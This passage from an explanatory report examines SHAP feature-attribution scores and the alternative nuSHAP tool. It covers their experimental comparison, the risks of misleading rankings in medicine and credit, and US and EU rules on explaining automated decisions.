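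These counts depend on how many values a feature can take. In the postcode example, insufficient income and the faulty postcode each count as one adversarial input, so the published formula still produces a tie. Huang and colleagues' software instead uses the share of inputs that alter the prediction, which makes the postcode's weight tiny. Neither version accounts for the size of an effect, so the three features still tie in the repayment model with a threshold of zero.

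AxFi is fast for decision trees, but for boosted trees trained on one vehicle data set, it took hundreds of thousands of times as long as the SHAP tool. It also assumes that features are independent, and the number of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially.

The experiments also show that the relevance requirement does little to determine the order of features. Huang and colleagues compared AxFi with a score that measures how often each feature occurs in abductive explanations. Both scores give zero to irrelevant features and only to those, yet on data about criminal reoffending they often produced different top features. For one person, the frequency score ranked months served in prison above marital status, while the Banzhaf version of AxFi ranked them the other way round. Both features are relevant, so the requirement can't determine which ranking is right.

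### Estimating the scores with nuSHAP

Computing exact corrected scores is NP-hard for the logical circuits described earlier, because the scores would reveal which features are relevant. Exact SHAP scores for these circuits, however, can be computed in polynomial time.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores using a sampling method that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009. The method draws random orders of the features, finds the feature that completes the guarantee in each order, and reports the share of orders in which each feature does so. The user chooses an error ε and a probability α, and the method draws enough orders for each estimate to be within ε of the exact score with probability at least 1 − α. The experiments use ε = 0.0015 and α = 0.015, which takes up to about 660,000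 orders by a normal approximation.

If the checks for a guarantee are exact, an irrelevant feature never completes one, so its estimate is always zero. Sampling noise therefore cannot make it rank above a relevant feature, which can happen with ordinary SHAP estimates. A relevant feature that very rarely completes a guarantee may also get an estimate of zero.

Checking that many sets against a large model would take too long, so nuSHAP checks them against a sample of inputs. A set counts as a guarantee if every sampled input with a different prediction differs from the instance in at least one of the set's features. The time for one check grows only with the number of features times the number of sampled inputs.

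Using a sample weakens the guarantee that irrelevant features score zero. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from a sample are "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". In the earlier example with the instance 1111, the sample gives features 1, 2 and 4 corrected scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but the right scores are 1, 0 and 0 if the model simply outputs feature 1. Relevant features can also wrongly score zero, as the approved applicant's collateral and guarantor do if every refused applicant in the bank's sample has too little income.

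Features with many possible values cause the same problem here as for conditional SHAP scores. If nobody else in the sample has exactly the same income as an applicant, her income counts as a guarantee by itself, and if all her values are unique, every feature gets the same score. Marques-Silva and colleagues assume that users group such values into ranges or allow a tolerance, but they mention neither when describing their experiments.

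### The comparison with the SHAP tool

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the two tools on ten tabular data sets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took 50 instances from each tabular data set and 20 digits, and gave nuSHAP the same sampled inputs that the SHAP tool used.

They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature of each ranking, then the top two, and so on down to the top five. At each depth it takes the share of features that the rankings have in common. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the top places matter most. The table shows the mean overlap with the SHAP tool's ranking by absolute value, next to the overlap one would expect from a random order:

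| Data set | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Random order | SHAP tool, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
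| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' results. That is true for MNIST, but in nine of the other ten data sets the overlap is well above what a random order would give. The five weights add up to only 31/32, which may explain why the overlap never reaches 1, a result they find surprising. Without a further adjustment, two identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 on iris, which has four features. The highest values they report are 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for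 iris, which suggests that the tools sometimes agreed completely.

Still, the rankings often differ, and sampling errors in nuSHAP can't be the whole reason. For corral and mux6, the samples contained nearly all of the 64 possible inputs, so nuSHAP's checks were almost exact. Much of the disagreement there is probably because the two scores measure different things.

The overlap figures cannot show which ranking is right. Marques-Silva and colleagues infer that the SHAP tool's measures of importance were misleading in almost all of their tests, because they regard nuSHAP as "guaranteed not to mislead". But they define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, and they built the corrected scores to agree with it. When the scores are computed from a sample, even that agreement holds only for relevance as judged on the sampled inputs. A fair test would have to fix a question in advance, such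 as which single change would reverse a prediction, and check which ranking leads to the right answer more often.

nuSHAP was faster on six data sets and slower on five. These results may overstate its speed, because it reused inputs that the SHAP tool had already generated and run through the model.

The designers of the scores ran all of these experiments, and none tested whether corrected scores help people understand a model better or make better decisions. Such a test should also include a group that sees the contrastive explanations. These show exactly what would have to change for a different decision, both for the approved applicant and for the refused applicant who meets none of the three requirements, whereas the two applicants get the same corrected scores. Scores might still be useful when there are too many explanations to read.

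## Why use in medicine, credit and safety-critical systems causes concern

In July 2026, Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as still a prototype. The ordinary SHAP tool remains the usual choice for ranking features, including in work on medical and financial decisions. By 2024, critics were warning that its use in high-risk and safety-critical fields should cause concern, and their main example was medical diagnosis. They fear that people will treat features that had no bearing on a prediction as important and overlook the ones that determined it.

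### From a wrong ranking to a wrong decision

A wrong ranking causes harm only if someone relies on it for a decision and nothing catches the mistake in time. In the meningitis tree, the harm would probably be small. For one patient, the absence of petechiae ranked second although it was irrelevant to the prediction, since the tree predicts the disease for him with or without them. A doctor who doubted the prediction might waste a few minutes examining the patient's skin again. An error in the patient's recorded age could change the prediction, but age ranked first, so the doctor would probably check it anyway.

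A medical model that behaved like the first college tree would be more dangerous, because SHAP ranks the deciding feature last in that tree. If a mistyped blood result had decided a patient's prediction, a doctor who checked the features in ranked order would check it last, or not at all.

A ranking can also lead reviewers to miss a fault in a model, even if every score is exact. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of complications by adding up points for eleven independent features. Ten are ordinary features that each apply to half of the patients and add 10 points. The eleventh is a mistake that adds 60 points for the 1% of patients whose images came from an old scanner. Each ordinary feature scores +5 or −5, so its mean absolute score is 5. The scanner feature scores +59.4 for the patients it affects and −0.6 for everyone else, so its mean absolute score is only 1.19. It comes last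 in the global ranking, and a chart of the top ten features leaves it out. A reviewer who also looked at the largest score each feature receives would find the error.

That fault is an accident, but a developer can also build a model so that its explanation hides a feature it uses.

### Medical research and engineering

Medical researchers may want to use a ranking to learn about a disease as well as a model. Létoffé and colleagues cite two recent studies of this kind. *Breast cancer prediction based on gene expression data using interpretable machine learning techniques* (Kallah-Dagadu, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) uses gene activity as features. The other, by England-Mason, MacEachern and colleagues (2025) in *NeuroToxicology*, looks at how exposure to chemicals before birth affects children's neurological development.

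A laboratory could use a ranking of genes to choose which to study next or include in a test. A health agency could use a ranking of chemicals to decide which to warn pregnant women about. Létoffé and colleagues list both the gene study and the chemical study among those that suggest interpreting SHAP's results further or having experts in the field assess them.

An expert who reviews a ranking of genes can fail to notice that it favours the wrong one. Genes often become active together, so two of them can carry almost the same information, like the identical features in the copy example. Chance may then determine which one the model uses, and so which one gets the high marginal score. Suppose the model uses the first gene, but only the second plays a part in the disease. An expert who looks up the first gene will find that it is active in tumours and may well accept the ranking, and the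 laboratory will study the wrong gene. Training the model again on different samples could reveal the problem, because the two genes might swap places in the ranking. Altering each gene's activity in living cells would be a more direct test.

A mistaken ranking of chemicals would be harder to correct, because nobody can deliberately expose pregnant women to a substance to test the ranking. If two chemicals usually occur in the same products, an agency might warn about the harmless one while exposure to the other continues.

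Rankings for individual patients reach the treating doctor more directly, as in the lung-cancer study described earlier. That study did not check whether the rankings were right for the physicians' questions.

For engineering, Létoffé and colleagues cite *Interpretable machine learning for battery prognosis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews ways to forecast the condition of batteries. An engineer who misread a ranking might blame heat for a failure that fast charging caused, and leave the real fault in the design. But engineers can test the ranking before anyone's safety depends on it, by charging some cells fast and keeping others hot. Létoffé and colleagues report no engineering case in which a ranking misled anyone.

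### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse-action notice that tells the applicant why or says that she has a right to ask. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the explanation to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

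A lender with a complex model needs a way to pick out a few features, and SHAP scores offer one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, modelled the screen in their experiment on professional risk tools. It showed short sentences, which they call "reason codes", beside the scores. Live systems of this kind must respond within milliseconds, so they may rely on a trained network's estimates of the scores, which add further errors.

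Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary gives two examples. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest short. Suppose the pass mark is 70:

| | Income | Credit history | Total |
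|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 38 | 34 | 72 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she is 8 points short on income and 14 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. The commentary accepts both methods. Because this system adds up points, the two methods differ only in their reference data, and the shortfalls are her marginal SHAP scores without the minus signs, so using SHAP scores for a simple scorecard does what the commentary already allows.

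The commentary also accepts other methods whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. It is hard to apply that standard to a model in which features interact, because a feature then has no fixed number of points to compare with an average. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, and refuses other applicants if they have missed payments and no savings. An applicant has a bankruptcy and missed payments, but she also has savings. If all eight combinations are equally likely and approval counts as 1, her SHAP scores are:

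| Feature | SHAP score | Would the bank approve her if only this changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | −5/12 | yes |
| Missed payments | −1/24 | no |
| Savings | +1/12 | no |

If the bank lists the features with negative scores, the notice will correctly give bankruptcy as the first reason and then add missed payments. But without the bankruptcy, her savings would have been enough to get her the loan despite the missed payments. The notice might satisfy the regulation because the model considers missed payments, but they did not cause this refusal. If she spent a year catching up on her payments while the bankruptcy stayed on record, the bank would refuse her again.

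Using signed scores prevents some mistakes. In the original loan example, the applicant with sufficient income but no collateral or guarantor had scores of +5/24 for income and −7/24 for each of the other two features. A notice listing only features with negative scores correctly leaves out income, but one listing the three largest absolute scores would include it. Conditional scores are riskier than marginal ones here because they can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses, and the lender cannot truthfully say it considered that feature.

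Another problem is that many lenders calculate a numerical score and then apply a cut-off, so the features that would change the decision can depend on where the cut-off is. The earlier model starts at a 50% chance of repayment and adds 30 points for sufficient income, 10 for collateral and 2 for a guarantor. An applicant with only sufficient income gets 80%, and her SHAP scores are +15 for income, −5 for collateral and −1 for the guarantor. If the cut-off is 85%, collateral would get her the loan but a guarantor would not. If it is 81%, either would be enough. The SHAP scores are the same in both cases because they explain the 80%, not the refusal. They add up to +9 even though she is refused, because her predicted chance of repayment is 9 points above average.

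A lender can check a proposed reason by changing that feature in the application and running the model again. For the applicant with the bankruptcy, two runs would show that the second reason is false.

### What US regulators say now

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the duty to give specific reasons still applied when lenders based credit decisions on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that the circular covered the use of machine learning in any aspect of those decisions. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them.

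The CFPB (2025) withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents it had issued since 2011. These included a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for their notices (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice and may reinstate some of them. Lenders still have to give the principal reasons, because withdrawing guidance doesn't change the act or the regulation, but they no longer have the plainest official statement of how that duty applies to machine learning.

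The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes. None concerns the notice of reasons, but one affects the search for proxies. The regulation no longer recognises liability for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Using a neutral feature now breaches this part of the regulation only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people on a protected basis. An audit finding that a model relies on neighbourhood as a stand-in for race would no longer establish a breach on its own.

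Other regulators still pay attention to proxies. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article also says the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

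According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), a Colorado law taking effect on January 1, 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI denies someone a loan or an account, the bank must show that person all the data it used and provide a way to correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A full list of the data does not depend on any ranking, so a misleading SHAP score cannot cause an item to be left out. However, an applicant with dozens of entries to check may well start with those mentioned in the notice of reasons.

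### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps explain the output.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in the act, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

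Neither article mentions SHAP or any other method, so the act neither requires nor forbids SHAP scores. The articles also don't set a test for whether an explanation is correct. Still, an explanation that omits the one fact that decided the case could hardly be a meaningful account of the decision's main elements.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as credit scoring. For AI in products covered by existing EU safety legislation, such as many medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so it is less clear whether people can rely on it sooner.

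EU data-protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A contrastive explanation provides this information more directly than a SHAP ranking does.

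### Calls for reassessment and the case for continued use

In April 2026, Létoffé and colleagues argued that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in publications that build on the SHAP tool. In his July talk, Marques-Silva went further and asked whether mass retractions should follow, perhaps of hundreds of thousands of papers. He warned his audience about high-risk uses and pointed to the many proposed uses in medicine.

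Retraction would be too severe for many of these papers. If a paper shows that a model predicts a disease well and adds a SHAP chart, misreading the chart doesn't affect the model's accuracy. If a paper correctly describes the scores as average shifts in the output, there may be no mistake. Reassessment makes more sense where a conclusion depends on the ranking, such as a claim that one gene drives a model's predictions or that a model doesn't use race. Researchers who still have the model can often rerun it to test such a claim, without first settling the dispute about SHAP.

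Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP's continued use from recent work by Zezhen He, including *Explaining model behavior across space and time* (2025), written with Yaron Shaposhnik. According to the passage, some studies have pointed out SHAP's limitations, but SHAP has proved effective and "contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering, and business", and Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. They are right about the citation count, which includes citations from critics.

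The discoveries are a better argument, but it is hard to tell how much credit SHAP deserves for them. If an experiment confirms that a top-ranked gene affects a disease, the discovery is sound even if the ranking described the model incorrectly. Judging the ranking also requires knowing how often top-ranked features fail such tests. If 100 laboratories each tested their top-ranked feature, 20 confirmed its effect, and only those 20 published, readers would see 20 successes and no failures. Readers who knew the true success rate was 20% could still conclude little without knowing how often features chosen by a simpler method pass the same test.

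When SHAP is used in decisions about patients or loan applicants, nobody tests its ranking of features before acting on it, so its mistakes can go uncaught. SHAP can be useful for choosing experiments even without a high success rate, because the experiments will catch its mistakes.

Some users rely on experts to catch misleading SHAP rankings. Létoffé and colleagues argue that this is clearly error-prone for complex models, but they do not measure how often experts get it wrong. Experts can reject a ranking that makes no medical or financial sense but, like the clinicians described earlier, they may well accept a wrong one that looks plausible.

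Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP scores and found that automatic quality checks poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt. No version did best on every check. One common check removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes less certain. The version with an all-zero baseline did best on this check, but reviewers found it more confusing than average. A lender or hospital that chose a version by such a check could therefore end up with explanations that its staff find harder to use.

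### Whether a SHAP ranking has harmed anyone

Nobody appears to have traced an injury, a wrongful refusal of credit or an engineering accident to a SHAP ranking. Létoffé and colleagues describe no such case in their call for reassessment. Their evidence consists of mathematical examples and comparisons of scores, which show that a ranking can give the wrong answer to a reader's question, but not that anyone has been harmed as a result.

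The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the rankings are safe, because this kind of harm would be hard to notice. An applicant who can't run the bank's model can't tell a false reason from a true one. After a misdiagnosis, a hospital might review the test results and the doctor's judgement but not have kept the SHAP chart the doctor saw. Even with the chart, investigators would have to show that the doctor would have decided differently without it. However, doctors and loan officers usually also see the prediction and the details of the case, so a wrong ranking may often not change what they do.

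Lenders are well placed to measure how often their notices put a less useful reason ahead of a decisive one. Regulation B requires them to keep consumer applications and the related notices for 25 months. A lender that has also kept the model can rerun each refused application with only the main problem stated in the notice corrected. If the application is still refused, the lender can test whether changing one of the other features would have reversed the decision. It could then look for applicants who fixed the stated problem, reapplied and were refused again for a reason the first notice left out. Those applicants would have lost time or money by acting on a misleading explanation.
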